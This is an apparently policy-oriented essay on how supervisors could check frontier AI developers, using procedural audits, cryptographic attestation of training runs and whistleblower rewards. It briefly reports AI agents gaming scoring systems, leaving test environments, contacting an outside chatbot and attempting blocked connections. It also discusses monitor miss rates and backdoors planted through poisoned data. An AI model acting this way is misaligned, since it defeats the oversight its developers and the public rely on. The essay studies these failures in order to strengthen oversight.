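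A plan that nobody enforces can still make a difference if writing it shows a firm how to save money. A manager who has to list every toxic chemical in the factory may find that some are unnecessary, and using less of them cuts spending. Bank capital is different because an honest estimate of risk makes lending more expensive. AI safety measures include both kinds. A developer benefits from finding a bug that lets agents waste computing power, so a duty to look for such bugs might work without much enforcement. It gains much less from delaying a release to investigate an ambiguous test result, so a supervisor should expect it to behave more like the banks in that case.

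### Procedures at AI developers

Some of the failures behind the July attack on Hugging Face were procedural. OpenAI can monitor its models' chains of thought, but it was not doing so in the evaluations where the attack took place. An examiner who compared the planned evaluations with the ones the monitor covered would have found this gap before the tests began. Monitoring might not have prevented the attack, but it could have alerted somebody sooner, as it did when an agent contacted an outside chatbot in September.

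The impossible tasks that frustrated many of the agents were a procedural failure too. A rule could have required someone to solve each task, or otherwise confirm that it had a solution, before giving it to thousands of agents. This would probably have removed most of the impossible tasks. An examiner could check a sample of the solutions by running them.

The warning signs that OpenAI's engineers noticed in May are harder to classify. An examiner could have asked whether staff recorded them and reported them to someone with the authority to stop the tests. But staff can follow a reporting rule and still miss what several small incidents have in common.

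An examiner who checked the procedures would not have learned why the agents tried so hard to understand the scoring system. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, argues in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that concentrating on the security of test environments is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. If Cotra is right, a test environment that an examiner correctly certified in January could fail to contain the company's agents by July.

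In October 2026, Anthropic reported that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. A process check would correctly confirm that the company had screened the data and that the data had passed, but the model could still be unsafe.

Michael Hsu, the former head of the OCC, thinks supervisors should look more at outcomes. In an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre on banks' use of AI, he argues that supervisors can follow a procedure faithfully while sorting risks into the wrong categories. For example, before Silicon Valley Bank failed, banks classified deposits in several ways, such as retail or wholesale, but the distinction that suddenly mattered was whether the deposits were insured. Hsu favours measuring how AI performs in use, attacking it to find weaknesses, and running a second model alongside it to compare the answers.

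This seems right for a bank's customer-service agent, which makes its mistakes in public every day. It is less helpful for a risk that may not appear until it causes a disaster. The meat inspectors' combination of plans and samples is probably a better model for AI developers than either alone, though the samples would have to measure smaller failures, such as agents leaving their test environments, that might lead to a large one.

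### Linking compliance to incidents

A supervisor could test whether good procedures make AI safer by recording how well a developer followed them on each large training run, evaluation and internal release, and counting the incidents. It would be better to compare these activities within the same company, much as Behn and colleagues compared loans within the same bank. Comparing whole companies would be misleading, since a careful company may have both better procedures and fewer incidents for other reasons, and there are too few frontier developers to compare.

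Suppose 10% of jobs with poor compliance lead to an incident, and 5% of those with good compliance do. Researchers would need about 435 jobs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 1% and 0.5%, they would need about 4,700 of each. Serious incidents should be much too rare to compare this way, so the study would have to count near misses, such as an agent trying a blocked connection.

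Teams that monitor their agents well will discover more incidents, which could make good procedures look harmful. The same outside investigators should therefore search both groups of jobs for incidents, using the same tools. To learn whether inspections themselves help, the supervisor could choose at random which jobs to inspect. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) reports that Californian workplaces inspected at random went on to have about 9% fewer injuries than similar uninspected workplaces.

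A supervisor could borrow another test from the trading rules and begin much sooner. Each developer would state in advance how often its monitor misses an agent's attempt to break the rules, and the supervisor would check the figure by planting such attempts. If a developer claimed a miss rate of 1% and its monitor missed 9 of 300 planted attempts, the claim would almost certainly be wrong, because a true miss rate of 1% would produce at least that many misses only about four times in a thousand. The supervisor could then see whether the developers with the best procedures also made the most accurate claims, and whether accuracy got worse before a big release, as it did at banks short of capital.

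Some of the data for the larger study should soon exist, because Illinois requires annual audits and California and New York require reports of serious incidents. The study would also need the states to share what they collect and developers to report near misses to them, which the incident reports may leave out.

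## Can a developer prove to an outsider what it did?

Anyone who inspects a developer's procedures depends mostly on records the developer keeps. A dishonest developer could delete a bad test result before the examiner arrives, or test a safe version of a model and release another. Attestation would let an outsider catch lies like these without understanding the model. Most of the cryptography behind it is decades old, and the hard part is applying it to a computation as large as training a frontier model.

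### Fingerprints, signatures and logs

The basic tool is a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files that produce the same string.

Suppose a developer is about to train a model on a secret dataset. It gives the supervisor the dataset's fingerprint, which doesn't reveal the contents. A year later, an examiner asks to see the data and computes the fingerprint of whatever the developer hands over. If the two match, the developer hasn't changed the data since. The same method works for code, test results and a model's weights. If the secret is easy to guess, such as a score between 0 and 100, an outsider could compute all 101 fingerprints and see which one matches. The developer therefore mixes in a long random number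 before computing the fingerprint and discloses that number later.

An examiner may need only one document out of a million. The developer can build a Merkle tree by hashing each document, then repeatedly hashing the resulting fingerprints in pairs until one is left. To prove that a document was in the set, the developer discloses that document and about 20 of the intermediate fingerprints, and keeps the other 999,999 documents secret.

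A signature shows who made a commitment. The developer signs a fingerprint with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The developer therefore can't later deny having made the record. A data supplier can sign a dataset, the developer can sign the model it trained, and an evaluator can sign the test result. If each record contains the fingerprints of the ones before it, nobody can change an early record without causing a mismatch with the fingerprints in later ones.

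To prove that its signed fingerprints existed by a certain time, the developer sends them to a public log that timestamps each entry and prevents anyone from changing or deleting it. An evaluator can then insist that the developer log a model's fingerprint before receiving the test questions. If the developer later trained the model on those questions, the new weights would have a different fingerprint.

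All of this takes little extra computation. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that hashing and recording the state of a 7-billion-parameter model at every step of fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, added less than 1% to the training time. A supervisor could require such records now. But they prove only that the developer hasn't changed its account since recording it, and a developer can sign and log a false record as easily as a true one. To detect a false record, an outsider has to connect it to the computation itself.

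### Rerunning part of the training

Training consists of many steps. At each one, the model processes a batch of data and the training program slightly adjusts the weights. An outsider who has the earlier weights, the batch and the settings can repeat the step and check whether the result matches the developer's record.

In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed "proof of learning" to settle disputes over who owned a model. Whoever had trained the model would have checkpoints, which are copies of its weights saved during training, and a judge could check the claim by repeating the training between some of them. Other researchers soon found ways to forge the evidence.

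A regulator faces a stronger opponent than a judge in an ownership dispute does, because the developer has at least as much computing power as it took to train the model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) adapts the method to this problem. The developer hands over a transcript with its data, code and checkpoints. It must also set the starting weights and data order in a way it can't manipulate, which blocks the known forgeries.

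To rerun every transcript in full, a government would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined. Choi and colleagues therefore added a test that needs little computing and can be run on every checkpoint. For a short time after training on a text, a model predicts it better than similar text it hasn't seen. If a checkpoint doesn't show this effect for the data that supposedly came just before it, the developer may have invented the checkpoint or skipped the data. The test worked on GPT-2 and on models with up to a billion parameters, and the checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computing used in the original run. However, they have no mathematical guarantee, and they will almost certainly miss a lie about only a few documents.

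### How many segments to recheck

Rerunning a sample gives stronger evidence, as long as the developer has committed to its records before anyone chooses the sample. *ReplayAudit* proposes choosing it with random numbers that a public service publishes after the developer has committed, so that neither side can influence the choice.

Suppose a fraction *f* of the segments of a training run is false, and an examiner rechecks *k* of them at random. Each check misses the falsehood with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance of finding at least one false segment is

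*1 − (1 − f)^k*

If 1% of the segments are false, an examiner who rechecks 300 segments has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. If one segment in 10,000 is false, the chance is only about 3%. The table gives other combinations for a very long run.

| Share of segments that are false | 30 rechecked | 300 rechecked | 3,000 rechecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 96% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
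| 1 in 100 | 26% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

The length of the run hardly affects how many segments need checking, which helps with frontier models. If a run has a million segments, 300 are only 0.03% of the work. Sampling is good at catching a developer that skipped a whole phase of safety training or trained for much longer than it said.

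Spot-checking a training run is bad at catching small changes, which can be serious. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that a few pieces of data can be enough to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. If the developer tampers with the weights at one step and then trains honestly from there, every later step will pass, so the examiner has to check the step where the tampering happened.

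Xia and colleagues tried to improve the chance of catching altered steps by choosing steps that looked unusual. They ranked each step by how much the model's error and weights had changed, and took most of the sample from the top 15%. With purely random sampling, they would have had to check 37 steps in a run of 100 for a 90% chance of picking at least one of five altered steps. When the alteration was a learning rate four times too high, the ranking reduced this to 12 steps, and the audit took about half as long. But they needed 46 checks, and the audit took 38% longer, when the alteration was to skip the update. The developer also supplies the figures used in the ranking and could smooth them, so an examiner should still choose many of the steps purely at random.

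They also ran a complete audit of a 7-billion-parameter model after planting three falsehoods in the record of 100 fine-tuning steps. Ten steps were chosen at random for checking. The first seven passed, but the eighth failed because the weights were recorded as unchanged and the rerun showed that they had changed. The audit stopped there, without reaching the other two falsehoods. It took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training.

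### Getting the same answer twice

An honest developer fails these checks if a rerun gives a slightly different answer, which it normally does. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them affects the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, it rounds the answer back to 1.00, and the same happens when it adds another 0.004. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.01. A graphics processor splits each sum among thousands of small units, and different models split it differently. The resulting differences build up over millions of steps.

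If an examiner accepted results that were only close enough, a developer could hide small changes inside the tolerance and let them add up. The alternative is to make the computers do everything in a fixed order, which slows them down. Xia and colleagues did this on matching hardware, and all 2,100 steps they repeated on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters came out identical to the last digit. For the 7-billion-parameter models, recording the training this way took 13 to 50% longer than ordinary training, and the fixed order accounted for nearly all of the extra time.

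Getting the same results from different kinds of hardware takes much more computing time. OPEN-1B, a 1.6-billion-parameter model from the company Gensyn, was trained so that an outsider can check its whole pre-training run (the first and usually largest stage of training) on ordinary processors from several makers. Donaghy and colleagues published the data, the code, a fingerprint for every step and a checkpoint for every hundredth step, and they want volunteers to share the checking. The training ran about five times slower than a well-optimised conventional version. A frontier developer wouldn't accept that slowdown or publish its data. But a supervisor could do the same checks in private and avoid most of the slowdown by owning a few of the same chips as the developer.

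Even then, to check a random step, an examiner has to start from the last checkpoint and repeat every step in between. OPEN-1B took roughly 85,000 steps. With checkpoints 100 steps apart, an examiner who picked 300 steps at random would have to repeat about 50 steps to reach each one, or around a sixth of the run in total. More frequent checkpoints would reduce this work but take up a lot of storage. For a model with 405 billion parameters, one copy of the weights takes up about 810 gigabytes.

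*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) avoids storing so many checkpoints by rechecking updates during training. After every update, the system adds a signed entry to a chain of records, with fingerprints of the data and of a compressed version of the weights. The compression is designed so that a change to the weights either shows up in the compressed version or has to alter a great many weights at once, which makes it easier to catch in other ways. The system also repeats about 1% of the updates, chosen at random. If 300 updates are false, it should catch at least one about 95% of the time, but it would catch a single false update only about 1% of the time.

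The method was tested on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The method almost always detected swapped, added or missing training data in the amounts that earlier research had found could poison a model. Anyone can later reliably check whether a particular document was in the training data without seeing the rest. A supervisor could use this to check whether a developer had trained its model on the questions in a safety test.

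However, the fast version of the system runs on the developer's own computers. A scrambled program makes the records, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't alter or imitate that program. This assumption is reasonable for academics competing on a public leaderboard, which is the use they built the system for. But a frontier developer with hundreds of skilled engineers, and AI models that are very good at reverse-engineering software, might well be able to do it.

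How best to check training by rerunning it is still an open research question, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces an outsider that a computation gave a stated result without revealing the secret data that went into it. For example, a developer could prove that the model with a certain fingerprint scored 62% on a test while keeping its weights secret.

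This is possible because some calculations are much easier to check than to do. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third, C, and each has 10,000 rows and columns. Repeating the work takes a trillion small multiplications. Instead, an examiner can choose a random column of 10,000 numbers, *r*, and compare A × (B × *r*) with C × *r*, which takes about 300 million. If C is wrong, the two answers will almost certainly differ. Neural networks consist mostly of multiplications like this. Proof systems combine more elaborate tests of the same kind with commitments that let the examiner run the tests without seeing the tables.

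Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing one is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a 2026 survey by Xia, Xu and Wang, compiles proving times. Proving that a 13-billion-parameter model processed 2,048 tokens correctly takes almost 15 minutes. Even when fine-tuning adjusts only a small set of added weights, proving one step takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At four minutes a step, a developer would need nearly three days to prove a 1,000-step run.

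The field is moving quickly, though. *zkDL* (2023) introduced the first such proof for deep-learning training. Attestable, a commercial system in the survey, proves the output of a finished model, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, at 53 tokens a second on a single processor, fast enough for some everyday use. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) ties its proofs to a policy on training data, so a developer could show that it had kept within a quota for a certain kind of data without revealing the data itself.

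A supervisor may not need proof of the training at all. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, prove only how well the finished model does on a test. The process has four steps:

- The auditor chooses how to score the model, for example by how often it refuses dangerous requests.
- The developer commits to the model's weights.
- The auditor chooses the questions, which the developer sees for the first time.
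- The developer runs the model and proves that the committed weights produced the score.

The time needed to produce a proof doesn't depend on how long the training took. For a model's main operations, it was 41 to 59 seconds at 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds at 13 billion, and the auditor could check the proof in under half a second. These times are for short texts of 512 tokens. The proof covers a simplified copy of the model that uses whole numbers, so somebody would have to show separately that the copy behaves like the original.

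### A blueprint for frontier models

That simplification is a bigger problem for proofs of training, because the proof would describe a slightly different computation from the one the developer's chips performed. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed a way to avoid this in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. They cite an estimate from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that existing methods would make training about 500,000 times more expensive, and they think proofs could instead add 2 to 10% to the cost.

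Under one proposed plan, the developer first commits to its data, starting weights and training procedure. During training, its chips hash the intermediate results at every step, while an auditor's device records fingerprints of the traffic between the developer's computers. The auditor then picks steps and randomly selects numbers from their results, and the developer has to prove that these numbers follow from what it committed to. Checking 4,605 numbers in a large table would almost certainly expose an error that affected 1% of them. Without the network device, a developer could invent a consistent set of records for a training run that never took place.

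Each proof could also include a running total of the computation used. The EU's AI Act applies stricter rules above about 10^25 operations, and it relies on developers to report their own totals. With the total included, a developer that had promised to stay below a limit couldn't exceed it without the proofs failing.

Nobody has built this system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working version could be ready in about three years, and they list 13 problems to solve first. The riskiest is proving the part of training that calculates how to adjust the weights. Nobody has yet done this in the way the plan requires, even for a model with a million parameters. The plan also leaves out reinforcement learning and models with many specialised parts, of which only a few are active at once. Many frontier models now have this design, and reinforcement learning is probably the stage a supervisor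 would most want to check.

Some computations depend on answers from outside the computer, such as a person's judgement, a laboratory experiment or a web page. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that no zero-knowledge method can work for every computation of this kind, at least in a standard idealised model of hash functions. But such a method is possible if whoever gives the answers signs them. For example, a developer that pays people to grade its model's behaviour could have them sign each grade they give. The signatures would show that the graders gave those grades, but not that the grades were right.

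### Protected hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a processor that runs code in isolation and signs a statement of which code it ran. Running code in an enclave is much faster than generating a zero-knowledge proof, but people have to trust the company that made the chip.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses an enclave to run safety tests when the developer and the auditor don't trust each other. The developer doesn't want the auditor to copy its model, and the auditor doesn't want the developer to see the test questions. The enclave starts up with published software and signs a statement confirming this. Both sides check the statement, then send in their material encrypted. The enclave runs the test and signs a record with the fingerprints of the model, the test and the result. This record goes into a public log. Later,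 when a customer uses the model, another enclave can confirm that the model's fingerprint matches the one in the record.

This would guard against a developer testing one model and releasing another, whether deliberately or by accident. The prototype ran a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It produced fewer than two tokens a second, against 202 for the ordinary version on a graphics processor, and cost about 48 times as much per token. Most of the difference arose because these enclaves couldn't use graphics processors. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version that can use them would cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary use. But they noted in 2025 that protected graphics processors couldn't yet work together in groups, which the largest models require.

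The result is only as trustworthy as the chip maker's control of its secret signing key. Anyone who stole the key, or forced the maker to misuse it, could produce statements that looked genuine. An American supervisor might accept this risk with an American chip maker, but China would be unlikely to. Running the same test on chips from several makers would help, because a cheat would have to fool all of them, but a fault in any one chip could leak the model. Researchers have published attacks on several kinds of protected hardware, so a supervisor would have to keep track of which chips it could still trust.

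### Finding training runs that nobody reported

A developer could provide perfect evidence about one training run without disclosing another. To rule out undisclosed runs, a supervisor has to account for the developer's chips.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) designed a system that would let developers prove to outsiders how they trained their models. Each specialised AI chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights held in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run and use it to explain any fingerprint an inspector found. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

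Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, so the sampling formula applies too. If a company has 100,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them for a hidden run, an inspector who examines 300 at random has about a 95% chance of picking at least one of those 1,000. Shavit acknowledges that the system can't detect small training runs, or runs on the hundreds of thousands of chips that manufacturers had already sold by 2023, many of which lack the necessary security features.

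Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think it would take six to ten years to design, certify and widely install chips for verification. Other researchers would therefore start with equipment that an inspector can add to an existing data centre. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that devices record network traffic and inspectors rerun a random sample of the work in rooms with no connection to the outside world. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify some agreements on AI with existing hardware, even under pessimistic assumptions.

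It might also be enough to show that a data centre is not training a frontier model. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* relies on the fact that thousands of chips training one large model have to exchange results constantly, while chips answering customers' questions can work in small, separate groups. An inspector could check that the groups are separate without learning what any of them is doing. Reinforcement learning may make the difference less clear, because much of it consists of running the model to produce attempts at a task.

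### Which questions the methods answer

The table sets these methods against the questions a supervisor might ask.

| Question | What could answer it | What people have shown so far |
|---|---|---|
| Has the developer changed this record since it made it? | A fingerprint in a public log | Works now, at any size |
| Did this test score come from this model? | An enclave or a zero-knowledge proof | 8 billion parameters in an enclave; the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model with a proof |
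| Did the developer train the model on this document? | A signed training record with random rechecks | 2 billion parameters |
| Did the training follow the stated procedure? | Rerunning a sample, or a zero-knowledge proof of each step | 1.6 billion parameters for a whole pre-training run; 14 billion for fine-tuning |
| How much computing power did the run use? | Chip records, network devices or running totals in proofs | Designs only |
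| Did the developer train any other large model? | Chip inspections, or proof that a data centre isn't training one | Designs and proposed protocols |
| Did the training reward the model for subverting its developers? | No method | |
| Was the safety test hard enough, and did the model recognise it? | No method | |
| Did the manager who approved the release understand the results? | No method; a signature shows only that the manager approved it | |
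| Is the model safe enough for its stated use? | No method | |

The last four questions require judgement about what the records mean. A developer that openly commits to a harmful dataset and trains on it as stated will pass every check. Donaghy and colleagues accept that auditing OPEN-1B doesn't remove its biases, though an auditor can be certain which data could have caused them.

That certainty still helps an examiner. If the developer can prove that it used only the training tasks its safety team reviewed, specialists can concentrate on judging those tasks because they know there are no others.

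Records of AI agents at work are harder to verify than records of training. An examiner can't rerun an afternoon in which an agent read web pages and exchanged messages with staff, because the pages and the staff's situation will have changed. The developer can log and sign each entry as the agent works, which prevents the developer from rewriting the record later. It could still leave some agents out, so the examiner would need to compare the log with the company's network traffic or computing use.

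### What a convincing trial would look like

So far, researchers have mostly tested these methods on small models they trained themselves. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to take part in early pilots of the stricter kinds of audit. A convincing pilot would use one of a developer's real training runs on thousands of chips, including the reinforcement learning. It would also assign some people to try to cheat.

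The cheats would work inside the company with its permission. They might add undeclared documents to the data, skip part of the safety training, or submit a different model for testing. The verifiers would not know whether or how the cheats had interfered. A developer couldn't afford to repeat a frontier run many times, so part of the trial would have to use smaller models. If the cheats falsified 1% of the segments in each of 20 smaller runs, and the verifiers rechecked 300 segments in each, the verifiers should detect cheating in about 19 of the runs. Detecting it in 15 or fewer would happen by chance only two or three times in a thousand, so that result would probably mean the cheats had found a way to evade the method.

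Honest runs would be just as important, because chips occasionally make errors that go unreported, and a strict check can't distinguish a faulty chip from a dishonest developer. If honest runs failed often, examiners would start to ignore failed checks. The trial should record how many honest segments failed and whether repeating them on other chips resolved the doubt.

Whether anyone used the method afterwards would depend on its cost. On a training run that costs $1 billion, an extra 5% is $50 million, which a government could reasonably demand of a developer if the evidence was good. A fivefold slowdown would be unacceptable. The developer would also want a second group to try to work out its trade secrets from everything the verifiers had received.

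In the hardest test, the cheats would train an extra model on 1% of the company's chips without reporting it. The verifiers would have to find it from chip records and network traffic, without knowing whether it existed.

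## Do rewards bring in what examiners miss?

Finding a secret training run from chip records and network traffic may take years of new engineering, but an engineer who worked on the run could reveal it in a phone call. No programme yet pays specifically for warnings about AI safety, so the evidence on whether money would bring in more warnings comes from cases of fraud against investors and the government.

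### Who exposes fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles on each to identify who first exposed it. Of the frauds that companies did not reveal themselves, employees exposed 17%, as many as the SEC (7%) and auditors (10%) combined.

"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" compares healthcare with other industries to see whether money leads employees to report fraud. The government pays for much of American healthcare, so an employee who reports fraud there can often claim a share of the money recovered under the False Claims Act. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% of those in other industries.

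The researchers tested three other ways healthcare might differ. Weak lawsuits were less common in healthcare than in other industries, which suggests that rewards weren't simply attracting bad claims. Staff in regulated industries might be more sensitive to wrongdoing, or healthcare companies might have fewer layers of management, so that more people see what executives do. Neither possibility explained the gap. But the whole sample had only 27 employee whistleblowers, so the healthcare figure depends on a few people. The study also covers only frauds that came to light, so it can't show how many stayed hidden.

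Another of their results should worry legislators who protect whistleblowers without paying them, as California does for AI. In 2002 Congress strengthened protection for employees who report accounting fraud at listed companies, but offered no reward. Employees then exposed 13% of the frauds that came to light, down from 18%. Part of that drop reflects the rise in the auditors' share, from 6% to 24%, after several reforms at about the same time. Still, there was no sign that protection alone brought more employees forward.

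### When courts raised the rewards

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, had a better way to separate cause from selection. An American appeals court's rulings bind only the lower courts in its own region. Between 1994 and 2007, three appeals courts made rulings that raised what informants could expect to earn under the False Claims Act. One ruling let informants claim more damages than they had first alleged. The timing of the rulings had little to do with how many people in the region wanted to report fraud, so the researchers could compare each region before and after its ruling with the rest of the country over the same years.

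The sample covered 5,138 lawsuits. After a ruling, the courts it affected received 6.9% more suits, or roughly one extra suit every five years for a typical court, which received about three a year. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average suit. The share of suits it joined and the share that ended in a settlement each rose by about 3%. If bigger rewards had mainly attracted opportunists, those shares should have fallen.

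The researchers also checked that informants had not moved their suits from other regions and that the department had not become keener on enforcement in general. Suits the department brought without an informant changed much less. The extra settlements suggest that longer investigations were a sign of better cases rather than murkier ones. The effects are modest, though these rulings only increased a reward that already existed. A new reward for AI employees would be a bigger change, and nobody has measured its effect.

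Other research looks at what happens after a report. Compliance Week's *Whistleblowers are even more costly than you thought* describes how Andrew Call and three colleagues combined government records of employees' allegations with American enforcement actions for financial misrepresentation. In the version of the study published in 2018, cases with a whistleblower had higher penalties for companies and longer prison sentences for executives. This is weaker evidence of causation, because people may be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would have led to heavier penalties anyway.

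Rewards may also prevent fraud, an effect that counting tips doesn't measure. The business school Chicago Booth reports an estimate that exposure to whistleblowing under state false-claims laws made accounting fraud about 7% less likely, with a similar effect for the SEC programme. Spagnolo and Nyreröd survey the research in *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* and call it "rather encouraging".

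### What happens to the people who report

Dey and colleagues also tracked up to 1,168 whistleblowers, comparing them with coworkers of the same gender and similar age who had held similar jobs. One, five and ten years after filing, the whistleblowers' income was 7 to 9% lower, or about $5,500 to $6,500 a year. The researchers estimated income from the neighbourhoods people lived in, so these figures are rough. Among 89 people whose careers they could trace online, the average gap between jobs was about a year, and 58% ended up in a job at least as good as the one they had left.

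That is less bleak than the famous cases suggest, though of those who first complained internally, only a fifth reported no retaliation. The researchers estimate the expected reward at about $140,000, which would cover more than 20 years of the lost income. But most informants receive nothing, and those who are paid wait four years on average. For an AI researcher who earned $1 million a year and lost 8.6% of it, the same sum would cover less than two years.

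SEC awards are larger but very uneven. The first row below comes from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), and the other two rows give the totals for the years since.

| Year to September | Awards | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

In the first quarter of the 2026 financial year, the SEC rejected all 24 whistleblower claims it decided (Whistleblower Network News, *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*). In August, the same site reported that the average award was at a historic low (Wang, 2026, *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*), but total payments for the year were more than twice those of 2025. An employee deciding whether to report can't predict from this record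 whether they would be paid or how much, which strengthens the case for fixed awards.

### Bad tips, late tips and tips that bypass the company

Two people sent the SEC more than 14,000 tips in the 2024 financial year and about 12,000 in 2025. The SEC also rejected award claims from 275 people in 2025 and barred five for making frivolous ones. Lawsuits take far more effort than tips, but they are often weak too. Fewer than 30% of those in Dey and colleagues' sample ended in a settlement. Higher rewards did not make the average suit worse, but somebody still had to investigate the bad ones.

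How large this problem would be for an AI supervisor depends on how many tips come from real insiders. If the supervisor received 500 tips a year and a specialist spent half a day on each, the work would occupy a little over one full-time specialist. If people used AI to send 50,000, it would occupy more than 100. The supervisor therefore needs a quick way to sort tips before specialists see them. It could ask informants to prove that they work for the developer, through a lawyer if they want to stay anonymous. It could still read other tips, but more slowly.

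If an engineer says that the monitor missed a certain group of agents on 3 May, an ordinary examiner can ask for that day's logs, but a specialist would still need to assess a claim that a model is probably deceiving its testers.

Late tips are not rare either. In 2025, the SEC paid only 48 people and cut eight awards because the informants had waited too long to report. Under the False Claims Act, a second informant generally can't bring the same claim as the first. A similar rule for AI developers would give people who know about a missing safety test a reason to report it before a colleague does, and several people are likely to know.

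Investigations can be slow even when informants report quickly. The Justice Department keeps a new False Claims Act suit secret, usually for about two years, so that it can investigate without alerting the company. Developers could release and replace several generations of models in that time. An AI supervisor should therefore act on a tip first, for example by inspecting the training run, and decide later whether to pay for it.

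Companies complain that rewards encourage employees to bypass internal channels. The Institute for Legal Reform's *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020) would cap the informant's share at 10% if they sued without telling the company first. The complaint has some merit, because a manager who hears about a broken monitor can fix it the same day.

But Dey and colleagues found no fall in internal reporting when rewards rose, and their estimate rules out a drop of more than about 1.5 percentage points. They couldn't see complaints that companies resolved without a lawsuit. Among the lawsuits, about 30% of those from employees who went straight to the authorities settled, compared with about 25% of those from employees who had reported internally first, so bypassing the company is not a good sign that a claim is frivolous. In *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against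 Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim and colleagues, 2010), nearly all the insiders interviewed had tried to fix the problem internally first.

The SEC raises awards for whistleblowers who use internal channels but doesn't require them to. The same approach seems right for AI. If whistleblowers had to report internally first, a developer hiding a training run would have time to alter its records.

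### The warnings and dismissals of 2026

Employees of AI companies have spoken out without any reward. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* lists three examples from one week in February 2026. A researcher resigned over the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which she thought could be used to manipulate people. An engineer wrote that he finally felt the existential threat from AI. And news emerged that OpenAI had fired a safety executive, Ryan Beiermeister, who had opposed letting ChatGPT produce sexual content. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* reports that the company says it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies.

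A reward programme would probably have paid none of them, because they objected to decisions already known outside the company or feared what might happen later. Such concerns can help an examiner decide which questions to ask, but they don't reveal a hidden violation.

The dispute that began in October concerns examiners more directly. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a report, first published in the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team for allegedly giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

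On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives their accounts. Korbak says the company told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company accused her of reading an executive's email. She says it had given her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. The three deny doing anything improper with METR or leaking to The Information, a technology news site, concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the letter says Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and that he believes the company fired them for putting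 safety ahead of its short-term interests.

OpenAI disputes this. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It told Forlini there was a pattern of misconduct, and said publicly that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no details, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

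In a similar earlier case, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, officially for sharing a document with outside researchers. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* reports his claim that the company told him he would have received only a warning if he had not also written a memo about its security. An employee who tells an outsider something useful has often broken a confidentiality policy, so a company can give the same reason for punishing a whistleblower as for punishing a careless employee.

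Money would not have resolved the October dispute, which is about what staff may tell an outside evaluator. California's AI law doesn't protect reports to one. If a public supervisor had run the investigation, the law could have exempted anything staff told the supervisor from company policy, and the supervisor could have demanded the evidence behind the dismissals.

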